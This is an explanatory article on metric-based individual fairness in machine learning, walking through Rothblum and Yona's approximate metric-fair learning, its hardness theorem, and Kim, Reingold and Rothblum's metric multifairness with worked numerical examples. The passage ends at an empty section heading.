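# Guy Rothblum, Gal Yona and colleagues on metric-based individual fairness

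## Treating similar people similarly, and why the exact rule is hard to learn

Individual fairness is a standard for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or an advertisement. It requires a decision rule to treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of that decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues defined this mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their method worked on a fixed list of people whose similarities were all known. Such a list is seldom available in machine learning, because a program learns a rule from data about some people and then applies it to others.

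Two papers applied the idea to learning. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, assumed that the learning program is given the similarity of any two people, and let it treat a small share of pairs unfairly. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assumed that the program is given similarity scores for only a small sample of pairs, and protected groups of pairs instead of each pair. Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona worked at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, and Michael Kim and Omer Reingold at Stanford University. Reingold had also co-written the 2011 paper with Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel.

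Both 2018 papers use a weaker standard than the original, partly because the exact rule can be hard to learn even for a program that is given the similarity between every pair of people.

### The exact rule

A predictor, written h, is a rule that gives each person x a number h(x) between 0 and 1, the probability that x gets the favourable decision. A metric, written d, is a function that gives the distance d(x, x′) between two people for one task, also on a scale from 0 to 1. A small distance means that the two deserve like treatment. A predictor has perfect metric-fairness, in Rothblum and Yona's term, if for every pair of people

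|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

If two people are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. At distance 0 their chances must be equal, and at distance 1 they can differ by any amount.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues stated it for decisions with any number of outcomes, such as which of several credit cards to advertise, and compared the two people's probabilities across all the outcomes. With two outcomes, their comparison reduces to the formula above. If a rule could answer only yes or no instead of giving probabilities, it would have to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart.

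The metric limits which rules the decision-maker can use, but it does not settle who should get the favourable decision. Within those limits, the decision-maker picks the rule that best serves its own purposes. Dwork and colleagues gave the example of two advertisers using a metric for creditworthiness. One may want to reach people with poor credit and the other people with good credit, and both can satisfy the condition. They imagined an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organization, supplying the metric, though they called its availability "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework.

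For a fixed list of people, a computer can find that best rule efficiently. The unknowns are the numbers h(x), one per person. Each pair of people adds two linear inequalities, because either prediction could be the higher one, so a list of 1,000 people gives 1,000 unknowns and 999,000 inequalities. The quantity to minimize is also linear, because a person's error is 1 − h(x) if the right answer for them is the favourable one and h(x) if it is not. This makes the problem a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A solution always exists, because giving everybody the same probability satisfies every inequality.

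Fairness can still reduce accuracy. Suppose two people are at distance 0.3, and the right answer is favourable for the first and unfavourable for the second. The first prediction can exceed the second by at most 0.3, so the two errors add up to at least 0.7. The sum can fall to 0 at distance 1, but at distance 0 it is always exactly 1 because both people must get the same prediction.

### Why equal group averages fall short

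Statistical parity is a simpler standard that compares only groups. It requires that members of a protected group get the favourable decision as often as everybody else. Kim and colleagues illustrated its weakness with a steakhouse whose owners want to keep out the members of some group R. Suppose there are 1,000 people in R and 1,000 outside it, and 100 people in each group are vegetarians. The owners show their advertisement to the 100 vegetarians in R and to 100 people picked at random outside it. Parity holds because 10% of each group sees the advertisement, but around 90 meat-eaters outside R see it and none of the 900 in R do.

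A metric based on eating meat rules this out. It puts any two meat-eaters at distance 0, so they must have the same chance of seeing the advertisement. Under the owners' scheme, meat-eaters outside R have a 10% chance and those in R have none, so all 810,000 pairs with one meat-eater from each group violate the condition.

Dwork and colleagues had called the general trick "subset targeting". They also described a nastier one, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group later. Parity also permits this, but a metric based on qualifications does not, because it requires qualified people in the group to fare as well as qualified people outside it.

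The protection depends on the quality of the metric, and even perfect metric-fairness does not guarantee equal group rates. Dwork and colleagues showed that, for a metric with values up to 1, the largest gap a perfectly fair predictor can produce between two groups equals their "earthmover distance", the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to make its distribution match the other's. If a metric follows credit scores and one group has much lower scores, that gap can be large. They describe how a lender hostile to the low-scoring group could replace the modest offer that low scorers see with a message meant to drive them away. The lender would lose most of its business with that group and little with the rest, and would still satisfy the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that requires equal rates between the groups and keeps the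 exact condition only within each group.

### From a sample to a population

A learning program, or learner, gets a training sample instead of a complete list. The sample consists of people drawn at random from a much larger population, each labelled with the right answer (+1 for favourable, −1 for unfavourable). From this sample, the learner must produce a predictor for everyone. Generalization means that what holds on the training sample also nearly holds in the population. Dwork and colleagues had mentioned the step from a subsample to the whole set as an additional challenge but had not pursued it.

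Accuracy generalizes well if the learner chooses among sufficiently simple predictors and the sample is large enough. This is because accuracy is an average, so a kind of person too rare to appear in the sample is also too rare to change the average much. Perfect metric-fairness, however, must hold for every pair of people, including pairs too rare to appear in the sample.

Suppose a group makes up one ten-thousandth of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people will contain none of its members about 90% of the time. A predictor could then give each member a probability of 0 and give 0.8 to people outside the group who are at distance 0 from them. This predictor may be perfectly fair on the sample but grossly unfair to everyone in the group, and its overall accuracy falls by at most one part in ten thousand. Rothblum and Yona make the same point with a small subset of people absent from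 the training data.

More data would shrink the groups at risk but not eliminate them. Checking candidate predictors against the metric itself, instead of on the sample, isn't a general solution either. The learner in Rothblum and Yona's setting knows the full metric, but their hardness theorem shows that no efficient learner can do this check for every metric and still predict well.

### The hardness theorem

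The proof starts from a task that is trivial without a fairness constraint. In the simplified version that Rothblum and Yona sketch, each person is a list of n entries, every entry is +1 or −1, and all lists are equally likely. The first entry is the label, so the linear rule w that outputs the first entry is always correct.

They then construct two kinds of metric, U and V. Under a metric of kind U, every person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label, and all other pairs are at distance 1. A secret string s of n − 1 bits determines each person's counterpart. Flipping the person's first entry, and each later entry where s has a 1, gives the counterpart. With n = 4 and s = 101, the counterpart of (+1, −1, +1, +1) is (−1, +1, +1, −1).

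A perfectly fair predictor must give both of them the same probability p. Its error is 1 − p on one and p on the other, so its average error on the pair is ½. The whole population splits into such pairs, so under U every perfectly fair predictor has an average error of exactly ½, the same as tossing a coin.

Under a metric of kind V, any two different people are at distance 1. The fairness condition then rules nothing out, and w is perfectly fair and makes no errors.

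What remains is to hand the learner the complete metric without giving away which kind it is. For this Rothblum and Yona use a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no polynomial-time program can tell from a truly random string. Here G turns n − 1 bits into 2n bits. The description of the metric contains a string y of 2n bits and a recipe for distances:

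- Two different people with the same label are at distance 1.
- For two people with opposite labels, write down a 1 for each later entry in which they differ and a 0 for each in which they agree, and apply G to the result. If the output equals y, the distance is 0. Otherwise it is 1.

Anybody can compute the distance between two given people quickly. Finding two people at distance 0 is another matter, because that amounts to finding an input that G turns into y. For metrics of kind U, y is G(s) for a random secret s. For metrics of kind V, y is truly random. G has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ outputs among the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so a random y is almost certainly not one of them, and then no pair of different people is at distance 0. (The preprint's proof of this step, Property 2, prints U where V belongs.)

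Let q be the probability that a polynomial-time learner, given a metric of kind V, produces a predictor noticeably better than guessing. The probability must be almost the same when the learner is given a metric of kind U. Otherwise one could run the learner, measure its predictor's error, and so distinguish the output of G from random strings, which no polynomial-time program can do. But under U every predictor better than guessing is unfair, so a learner that reliably delivers perfect fairness must have a q close to 0. It then does little better than guessing under V too, even though the faultless rule w is available there.

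The training sample doesn't help the learner detect the hidden pairs. With n = 100, a sample of a million people contains about half a trillion pairs, and the chance that any of them is a hidden pair is below one in 10¹⁸. The learner can see that w is fair and accurate on the sample, but it cannot certify that w is fair outside it. The full theorem replaces the lists with points in a ball and leaves a wide gap between the two labels, so difficulty in separating the labels does not explain why the task is hard.

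### How much the theorem rules out

The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. This assumption is enough to supply the pseudorandom generators the proof uses, since Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 how to build one from any one-way function. It is about the weakest assumption that cryptography can be based on, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly cannot be solved quickly. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described that question as unsolved in late November 2026. Rothblum and Yona note that if P = NP, perfectly metric-fair learning would be tractable.

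The obstacle is computing time, not missing information. Rothblum and Yona describe a learner that goes through all possible predictors, checks each against every pair of people, discards the unfair ones and keeps the most accurate of the rest. This takes exponential time. Even a shortcut specific to this construction, trying every possible s, would take about 6 × 10²⁹ attempts at n = 100.

A bigger reservation is that Rothblum and Yona's metrics are, as they concede, "arguably contrived". A regulator seems unlikely to publish a fairness metric that contains a cryptographic generator. The theorem rules out an efficient, perfectly fair and accurate learner that works for every metric. It leaves open whether natural metrics cause the same problem, and some clearly do not. For example, suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their credit scores, rescaled to run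 from 0 to 1. Then any predictor that depends only on the rescaled score, and never changes faster than that score does, is perfectly fair to everyone, whether or not they are in the sample.

Rothblum and Yona allowed any metric but relaxed the condition, asking that it hold, with a little slack γ, for all but a small fraction α of random pairs. Under a metric of kind U, only about one in 2ⁿ pairs is hidden, so the simple rule w now passes, even though it treats every person differently from somebody at distance 0.

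## Allowing a small share of unfair pairs

Rothblum and Yona call their relaxed condition approximate metric-fairness. A predictor h satisfies it, for a chosen share α and slack γ, if

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α,

where x and x′ are two people drawn independently from the population. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, for example, the two predictions may differ by more than the distance plus 0.05 in at most 1% of random pairs. Setting both numbers to 0 brings back the exact rule.

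The learner receives the whole metric and a labelled training sample. Rothblum and Yona treat fairness as a hard constraint, such as a regulator might impose, so the learner cannot trade fairness for accuracy. It must find an accurate predictor among those that satisfy the constraint.

### Whom the condition protects

When α is above 0, the definition protects groups but guarantees nothing to any single person. Here, two people have a grievance against each other if their predictions differ by more than their distance plus γ. The better-treated person also has a grievance, because the condition ignores the direction of the difference. Rothblum and Yona prove that if α₁ × α₂ is at least α, then at most a share α₁ of people have grievances against more than a share α₂ of the population.

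With α = 0.01, at most 10% of people can have grievances against more than 10% of the population. Otherwise, more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of random pairs would violate the condition. For the same predictor, at most 2% of people can have grievances against more than half the population. The bound covers every group, including those that nobody named in advance.

However, this allowance can leave small groups unprotected. Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of the population, or 50,000 people in a country of 10 million. A random pair contains one member and one non-member with probability 2 × 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.00995, just below the allowed share of 0.01. The predictor can therefore treat every member unfairly relative to everyone outside the group and still pass.

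Larger groups can also go unprotected if few outsiders resemble them. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and its members are at distance 0 from a certain 10% of people outside it and at distance 1 from the rest. A predictor could give the members a probability of 0 and their outside counterparts 0.8. The violating pairs make up 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1% of all pairs, so this predictor also passes. Rothblum and Yona describe every group significantly larger than α as protected, on average, relative to similar outsiders. Here the group is five times as large as α, so their description overstates the protection when similar outsiders are few. This happens because α is a share of all pairs, including the many that are too far apart to count as violations.

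The slack γ also matters because it applies to every pair. With γ = 0.1, a predictor could score every member of a minority 10 percentage points below identical people outside it without a single violation. Rothblum and Yona intend α and γ to be small constants. Lowering α to 0.001 would mean that members of the 0.5% group could be treated unfairly relative to at most about 10% of the population on average, but a smaller α takes more data to enforce.

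### What the learner must deliver

Rothblum and Yona call their learning goal "probably approximately correct and fair" learning, or PACF learning, after Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct learning. The user chooses α and γ, a failure probability δ and an error tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a predictor that

- is approximately metric-fair in the population, and not only on the sample;
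- has an average error within ε of the best predictor in a stated class of fair predictors.

The learning is agnostic, meaning it requires no assumptions about how the labels arose. This suits the problem because a simple predictor that matches the labels perfectly may still be unfair under the metric.

Strong and relaxed PACF learning have the same fairness guarantee but different accuracy guarantees. In strong PACF learning, the learned predictor must be nearly as accurate as the best predictor that is fair at almost the same α and γ, and more data can make the difference in these values as small as the user likes. In relaxed PACF learning, it must be nearly as accurate as the best predictor that meets a stricter fairness standard, and more data does not remove the gap between the two standards. Fewer predictors meet the stricter standard, so the best of them may be less accurate.

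Given unlimited computing time, strong PACF learning is possible for any class of predictors that is not too complex. The learner uses the same exhaustive search as for the exact rule, but checks fairness only on the sample, with slightly tighter settings. This is enough only if fairness on the sample carries over to the population.

### Why fairness now generalizes

Rothblum and Yona split the sample into pairs so that nobody appears twice. A sample of 1,000 people gives only 500 such pairs, but they are independent random draws from the population, so standard statistical theory applies. The sample contains 499,500 pairs in total, but these overlap, and one unusual person appears in 999 of them. They note that averaging over all the pairs would also work, but would not converge faster.

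For one predictor fixed in advance, about 740 randomly drawn pairs are enough to estimate the share of violations to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. But a learner chooses its predictor using the sample, and with many candidates, some may look fair by chance. So the estimate has to be close for every predictor in the class at once.

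The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the class is. Rothblum and Yona measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best-matching predictor in the class can match random labels of +1 or −1, one for each person in the sample, averaged over all possible labelings. More flexible classes can match random labels more closely. The theorem covers classes whose complexity on m people is r/√m, where r reflects how flexible the class is.

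A pair either violates the fairness condition or doesn't, so a tiny change in a prediction can turn a fair pair into an unfair one. Limiting the predictors' complexity therefore does not directly limit the complexity of the violation counts. The proof instead uses a penalty that rises gradually. The penalty is 0 until the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by γ, then rises linearly with slope G, reaching 1 when the excess is γ + 1/G.

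The sloped penalty is at most the violation count with slack γ and at least the count with slack γ + 1/G. So if violations at γ are rare in the sample, the average sloped penalty in the sample is small. Because the slope is gradual, the average penalty is also small in the population, so violations at γ + 1/G are rare there too. A steeper slope reduces the added slack, 1/G, but requires more data.

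Let ε_α and ε_γ be the amounts by which the user will let α and γ worsen between sample and population. A sample size of order

r² ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² ε_γ²)

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class that is fair on the sample at (α, γ) is then fair in the population at (α + ε_α, γ + ε_γ). Halving one tolerance multiplies the sample by 4, and halving both multiplies it by 16. Rare groups no longer block generalization, because they contribute few pairs and the condition tolerates a few bad ones.

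Because the constants in the proof are very large, the stated bound comes to about 1.3 billion people for the linear predictors described below, with both tolerances at 0.05 and a 5% failure probability. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer people may be enough in practice. Someone with the metric could also test a finished predictor on about 1,500 new people, since the 740-pair calculation applies once the predictor is fixed.

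### An efficient learner for linear predictors

Searching a whole class takes exponential time, so Rothblum and Yona also look for faster methods. They begin with linear predictors. Each person is a list of numerical features x, scaled to have length at most 1, and the predictor is

h(x) = (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2,

where ⟨w, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the features. The list of weights w also has length at most 1, which keeps h(x) between 0 and 1.

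Efficient optimization methods work well when the set of allowed solutions is convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed solutions is also allowed. Limiting the number of violations produces a set that is not convex. For example, with ten pairs at distance 0 and α = γ = 0.1, one violation is allowed. Suppose predictor A's predictions differ by 0.6 within the first pair and by 0 within every other pair, while predictor B's differ by 0.6 within the second pair and by 0 within every other pair. Each predictor has one violation, so both are allowed. An equal blend of the two can have predictions that differ by 0.3 within both the first and second pairs, which makes two violations, so it is not allowed.

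Rothblum and Yona therefore limit the average excess over the pairs. A pair's excess is the amount by which the difference in treatment exceeds the distance, or 0 if the difference is within the distance. In the example, the average excess is 0.06 for A, B and their blend. Blending two predictors never raises the average excess above the higher of their two values, so a cap on it is a convex constraint. The learner then minimizes error on the sample while keeping the average excess within a cap κ, which takes polynomial time. The learner is given the whole metric but uses only the distances within the disjoint pairs for this step.

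The right budget is κ = αγ. With α = γ = 0.1, κ is 0.01. If more than 10% of pairs had an excess above 0.1, the average excess would be above 0.01, so any predictor within the budget is fair at (0.1, 0.1) on the sample.

The converse is false, and accuracy suffers as a result. Predictor A passes the count, but the learner rejects it because its average excess is six times the budget. A predictor is guaranteed to fit the budget only if it meets a much stricter standard. If it is fair at (α′, γ′), at most a share α′ of pairs have an excess above γ′, and no excess is larger than 1. The average is then at most α′ + γ′, so the predictor fits the budget if this sum is at most 0.01, as it is for (0.005, 0.005).

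So the learner guarantees fairness at (0.1, 0.1), but its accuracy guarantee is only against predictors that are 20 times stricter in both parameters. The sampling tolerances tighten that comparison slightly more. At α = γ = 0.01, the budget is 0.0001, and an even split gives (0.00005, 0.00005), which is 200 times stricter. Because of this gap, the algorithm is a relaxed PACF learner. It is still guaranteed to be about as accurate as the best perfectly fair linear predictor, and it may be more accurate.

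### Steeper predictors

The output of a linear predictor changes slowly with its input. Suppose an employer wants to interview candidates whose quality score, on a scale from −1 to 1, is above 0. Whatever its weights, a linear predictor based on that score can give candidates at −0.1 and 0.1 interview probabilities no further apart than about 45% and 55%. Logistic predictors pass the weighted sum z through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−4ℓz)), whose steepest slope is ℓ. With ℓ = 10, the two candidates get about 2% and 98%. Rothblum and Yona allow any steepness up to a chosen limit L.

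The logistic curve makes the fairness constraints non-convex again, even with an excess budget. Ordinary logistic regression avoids a similar problem by using a convex measure of error, but the fairness constraints apply to the predictions themselves. Rothblum and Yona instead search a larger class of predictors. This is called improper learning because the result need not be a logistic predictor.

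They use a construction that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan published in 2011. It replaces each person's features with an infinitely long list that includes products of the original features. A linear rule on the long list can behave like a polynomial in the original features, and polynomials can closely imitate the S-shaped curve. The fairness constraints are convex in this new space. The computer never has to write out the long lists, because a simple formula, called a kernel, gives the inner product of any two of them:

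K(x, x′) = 1 / (1 − ½⟨x, x′⟩).

The best rule is a weighted combination of the m training examples, so the computer has to find only m weights.

Imitating a steep curve takes very large weights in the new space, and their permitted size, B, grows exponentially with L. The required sample grows at least in proportion to B, and the running time grows with the sample. For any fixed L the algorithm is polynomial in the other quantities, but B is enormous even when L is small. With L = 3 and all tolerances at 0.1, B is about 2.7 × 10⁶⁶. Judging by its proof alone, the algorithm seems impractical. Rothblum and Yona expect good accuracy only when a wide margin separates the two labels, and they acknowledge that a known hardness result suggests this method cannot avoid the steep dependence on L. They leave open whether another method could.

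### Later algorithms and tests

The 2018 paper contains no experiments. Its authors suggested empirical studies of how particular metrics affect accuracy, and later researchers have tested related methods.

The closest follow-up is Cao and Lan's *Active approximately metric-fair learning* (2022). In active learning, the learner chooses which people's labels to ask for, so it can use fewer of them when labels are hard to get. Cao and Lan proved that their learner can reduce unfairness to a level ε with on the order of log(1/ε) labels, while earlier methods typically needed on the order of 1/ε². Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 then doubles the number of labels instead of multiplying it by 100. On three data sets, their learner improved fairness with fewer labels than the version that does not choose its examples, at comparable accuracy. They tested both linear and non-linear models.

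In *Metric-Fair Active Learning* (2022), Shen, Cui and Wang proved a similar saving for rules that approve a person when a weighted sum of features is positive. Checking metric-fairness requires only people and the distances between them, so their algorithm draws many unlabelled people and uses few labels. The number of unlabelled people it needs still grows as 1/α².

This theorem is narrower than the 2018 results. Shen and colleagues assume that some rule is perfectly fair and that the features follow a log-concave distribution (a family that includes the bell curve) with variance 1 in every direction. These two assumptions contradict each other if distances run from 0 to 1. The squared difference between two random people's scores averages 2, so some pairs' scores must differ by more than 1, the largest possible distance. Shen and colleagues note that the analysis extends to metrics with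 a larger maximum, and the theorem needs that extension. Their fairness condition also applies to the score, not the final decision, so two nearly identical people whose scores fall on either side of zero can get opposite decisions.

Shen and colleagues also criticize the average excess, because a small violation adds less to it than to a count of violations. Their replacement adds at least 1 for every violation, but it also adds 1 for any two people at distance 0 who get identical scores. A metric that puts many pairs at distance 0 therefore makes their constraint impossible to meet.

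*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, by Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), takes a more practical route. They define fairness as a cap on average excess beyond a slack, so their learner is compared with the best predictor that meets the same standard. Their algorithm repeatedly calls an ordinary classification program and runs in polynomial time if that program works as intended. They describe their generalization guarantee as "somewhat tighter" than Rothblum and Yona's. Their experiments used COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, and took the fairness constraints from 43 people's judgments instead of a known metric. The algorithm converged quickly, and a small fraction of the constraints caused most of the conflict with accuracy.

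Other methods give up the hard constraint. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) describes how to adjust the outputs of a trained model. The method links people according to their similarity and penalizes different outputs for linked people. It is easy to compute, but the penalty lets the user trade fairness against accuracy, which Rothblum and Yona ruled out.

Rothblum and Yona's guarantees all concern probabilities, but a lender eventually has to say yes or no. If it flips a separate coin for each applicant, two identical people with a 50% chance of approval will get different answers half the time. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) analyses a simple remedy: draw one random threshold between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose probability is above it. Identical people then always get the same answer, and any two people x and x′ get different answers with probability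 |h(x) − h(x′)|, the difference between their approval probabilities, so the rule stays as fair as the original predictor. If the lender instead draws from a finite list of N yes/no rules, unfairness of at least 1/N remains unless every rule on the list is trivial.

More recent work has moved towards larger models and unknown metrics. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) lists methods from 2023 and 2025 that train deep neural networks with provable individual-fairness guarantees. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), Olson, Deng and colleagues estimated a metric from answers to questions about which of two people is more like a third. In their experiments, predictors that were fair under the estimated metric were similarly fair under the true one.

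## Protecting groups of pairs when the metric is mostly unknown

Rothblum and Yona's learner can look up the distance between any two people. Kim and colleagues assume the learner has only an expert panel's scores for a random sample of pairs. The scores can be noisy as long as they are right on average. If experts would rate a pair 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 with equal probability, the distance is 0.2, but the learner may receive any of the three scores.

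Kim and colleagues also assume nothing about the metric's form. The metric may depend on facts that the learner cannot see, such as race where the law forbids a lender to use it. The distances could then look arbitrary, and the learner might be able to infer little about other pairs from the scored ones. No learner can guarantee fair treatment for every pair from such a sample, so Kim and colleagues require fairness on average over large sets of pairs.

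Predictions in their paper range from −1 to 1, and distances from 0 to 2. A prediction f corresponds to a probability of (f + 1)/2, so a gap of 0.2 between two predictions means a difference of 10 percentage points in probability.

### Metric multifairness

A comparison, written S, is a set of pairs of people, such as all pairs with one applicant from each of two towns. The user chooses a collection C of comparisons and a tolerance τ. A predictor f satisfies metric multifairness if, for every comparison S in C,

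E_S |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ E_S d(x, x′) + τ,

where E_S is the average over random pairs from S. In words, the average gap between predictions can exceed the average distance by at most τ.

If every pair were its own comparison, this would be the exact rule with a tolerance of τ. But a small sample would miss almost all of those comparisons. Kim and colleagues therefore require each comparison to have weight at least β, meaning that a randomly sampled pair falls in it with probability at least β.

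A regulator can sample some kinds of pairs more often than they occur in the population. For a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, the regulator could raise the share of pairs with one member and one outsider from about 1% to 10%.

### Why comparing races or genders is not enough

Kim and colleagues use a lending example to show the weakness of the obvious choice for C, a short list of comparisons between traditionally protected groups. The lender's metric is an adjusted credit score. Population P has better credit overall than population Q, but both contain qualified people.

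Suppose 80% of P and 20% of Q are qualified. Two people are at distance 0 if they are both qualified or both unqualified, and at distance 1 otherwise. The average distance between a member of P and a member of Q is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A predictor that gives everyone in P 0.34 and everyone in Q −0.34 has a gap of 0.68 on every such pair, so it passes even with τ = 0. But an unqualified member of P gets a 67% chance of a loan, while a qualified member of Q gets 33%.

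Adding to C a comparison between the qualified members of P and those of Q rules this out. Its average distance is 0, so the average gap can be at most τ. If P and Q each make up half the population, these pairs are 8% of random pairs, which is enough for a β of 0.05.

The learner does not know in advance which comparisons have small average distances, so C has to be large and varied. Kim and colleagues suggest including every comparison that a simple enough computation can pick out, for example by checking a few yes/no features or following a short decision tree. This is the "computationally-bounded awareness" in their title. Restricting C this way also limits the protection. If no simple test on the recorded features can identify the qualified members of Q, C will not contain the comparison they need.

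### What an average guarantees for individual pairs

When a comparison has a small average distance, the guarantee also limits the gap in treatment for most of its individual pairs. Suppose the average distance is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, so the average gap is at most 0.05. If more than 25% of the pairs had gaps above 0.2, the average would exceed 0.05. So at least 75% of the pairs have gaps of at most 0.2, and therefore at most 0.2 more than their distance. Kim and colleagues prove the general version in Proposition 1. If the average distance is at most ε, then for any p, at least a share 1 − p of the pairs have gaps that exceed their distance by no more than (ε + τ)/p.

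The remaining pairs can fare much worse. In this example, 2.5% of the pairs could have a gap of 2, the largest possible, if the others had none.

Averaging can hide more unfairness when distances within a comparison vary. Suppose one pair is at distance 0, another is at distance 1, and the predictions within each pair differ by 0.5. The average gap and the average distance are both 0.5, so the two pairs pass together even though the members of the first pair should have been treated equally. A comparison made up of many such pairs passes for the same reason. The unfairness is detectable only if C also has a comparison that contains the pairs at distance 0 without the others.

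In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues describe this as a possible form of abuse and offer a stronger condition that prevents it. The condition caps the average excess over all pairs, as Rothblum and Yona's efficient learner does. In the example, the excess is 0.5 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.25. A cap of κ = βτ ensures that every set of pairs with weight at least β satisfies the multifairness inequality, even if nobody listed it.

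The stronger condition needs better data. Noise in the experts' scores cancels out when distances are averaged, but not when excesses are. Suppose a pair's gap and distance are both 0.5, and experts score the distance as 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The true excess is 0, but the measured excess is 0.2 half the time, so it averages 0.1. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed exact distances for this condition. Their algorithm also draws new distances at every step, and it needs nearly the whole metric if the predictions don't have to follow a simple formula, such as a linear one.

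Requiring perfect fairness can also greatly reduce accuracy, as an artificial example in the same version shows. A population is divided at random into two halves. People in the same half are at distance 0, people in different halves are at distance 2, and a coin toss gives each person a label of 1 or −1. A perfectly fair predictor must treat everyone in the same half alike, so it does hardly better than guessing.

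Now suppose the user fixed C before the division. Each large comparison will almost certainly contain about as many pairs from the same half as from different halves, so its average distance is about 1. A predictor that gets every label right also has an average gap of about 1, because two labels are equal half the time and 2 apart otherwise. This predictor therefore satisfies metric multifairness with a small τ.

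However, a quarter of all pairs are in the same half and have different labels. The faultless predictor treats the two members of each such pair as differently as possible, even though the metric distance between them is zero. All the extra accuracy comes from this unfairness, which C cannot detect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that metric multifairness is weaker and call for empirical studies of the trade-off.

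### The learning algorithm

Kim and colleagues' main algorithm learns linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum of a person's features and cut it off at −1 and 1. It is a version of switching subgradient descent, a method that Yurii Nesterov published in 2009. Starting from any allowed weights, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Estimate each comparison's average gap minus its average distance.
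2. If any of these differences is above 4τ/5, change the weights slightly to narrow the gaps in that comparison.
3. Otherwise, save the current weights and then change them slightly to reduce the prediction error on a labelled example.

At the end, the algorithm outputs the average of all the saved sets of weights. The estimates in step 1 are accurate to within τ/5, so every saved set satisfies the condition with tolerance τ. The constraints are convex, so the average satisfies it too.

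The number of repetitions depends on τ, the number of features and the permitted size of the weights, but not on the size of C. With high probability, the learned predictor's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor satisfying metric multifairness with zero tolerance by at most a constant multiple of τ. Every perfectly metric-fair linear predictor satisfies metric multifairness with zero tolerance, so the learned predictor is also nearly as accurate as the best perfectly metric-fair one.

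The algorithm uses the experts' scores only to estimate one average distance per comparison. Narrowing the gaps in step 2 takes people's features but no distances, so the same scores serve for every repetition. The number of scored pairs needed grows as

log|C| / (βτ²),

where |C| is the number of comparisons. The sample has to be larger when comparisons are rarer or the tolerance is tighter, but enlarging C costs little.

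For example, suppose 200 yes/no features describe a pair, such as whether the first person has a degree or whether both live in the same city. Let C contain every comparison that fixes the answers to four of these features, about 1.03 billion comparisons in total. With β = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 41,500 scored pairs, before constants and further logarithmic factors. Fixing five answers instead of four increases the number of comparisons to about 81 billion, but the number of scored pairs rises only to about 50,200.

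The minimum weight, β, is the tighter limit here. Fixing four independent, evenly split features picks out 6.25% of pairs, while fixing five picks out 3.1%, below β. Allowing these smaller comparisons would mean lowering β, and halving β doubles the sample needed.

With constants included, Hoeffding's inequality gives a requirement of about 2.4 million scored pairs to estimate all 1.03 billion average distances to within τ/5 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, but it is far more than a panel of experts could score by hand.

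### Searching a large collection

A billion comparisons need only modestly more data, but the computer still has to check them all at every repetition. Kim and colleagues show how agnostic learning can replace this search.

Each pair's label is its current gap minus its distance. If a comparison in C violates the condition, the labels inside it average more than τ, so membership in the comparison correlates with the labels. Finding a membership rule that correlates with the labels nearly as strongly as the best one in C is an agnostic learning problem.

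The agnostic learner may find a rule outside C, but the algorithm can still use it to correct the weights. If no rule correlates strongly enough, no comparison in C has a serious violation. An efficient agnostic learner takes time polynomial in log|C|, which is only about 21 in the example. This approach may need more scored pairs. The accuracy guarantee also changes, because the benchmark predictor must be fair on every rule the agnostic learner could output, which may be stricter than fairness on C.

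### Limits on any algorithm

Kim and colleagues prove two lower bounds by hiding a secret rule in the distances. In the first version, the ideal prediction is 1 for everyone in a large group and 0 for everyone in a smaller group. The secret rule selects some members of the smaller group and puts them at distance 0 from everyone in the large group. A fair predictor must give these people predictions near 1, and an accurate one must give the rest of the smaller group predictions near 0. Anyone who finds a predictor that is both fair and accurate has therefore found the secret rule.

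The number of distances must grow at least in proportion to log|C|. To see why, suppose each member of the smaller group is a string of 30 bits, and the rule selects a member if a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. There are about a billion possible subsets, and C contains a comparison for each. One distance reveals only whether one member is selected, so the learner needs at least about 30 distances to identify the subset. With substantially fewer, its predictions are hardly better than with none. The proof treats β and τ as constants, so it does not show that the factor 1/(βτ²) is necessary.

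The bound on running time relies on secret rules that no efficient program can learn, which exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. Because of these rules, the running time for some collections C must grow at least as fast as |C| raised to some fixed positive power. So agnostic learning can shorten the search only when C has a helpful structure.

Both bounds apply to learners that must be accurate as well as fair. Giving everyone the same prediction satisfies metric multifairness without any distances.

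### Adjusting and checking an existing model

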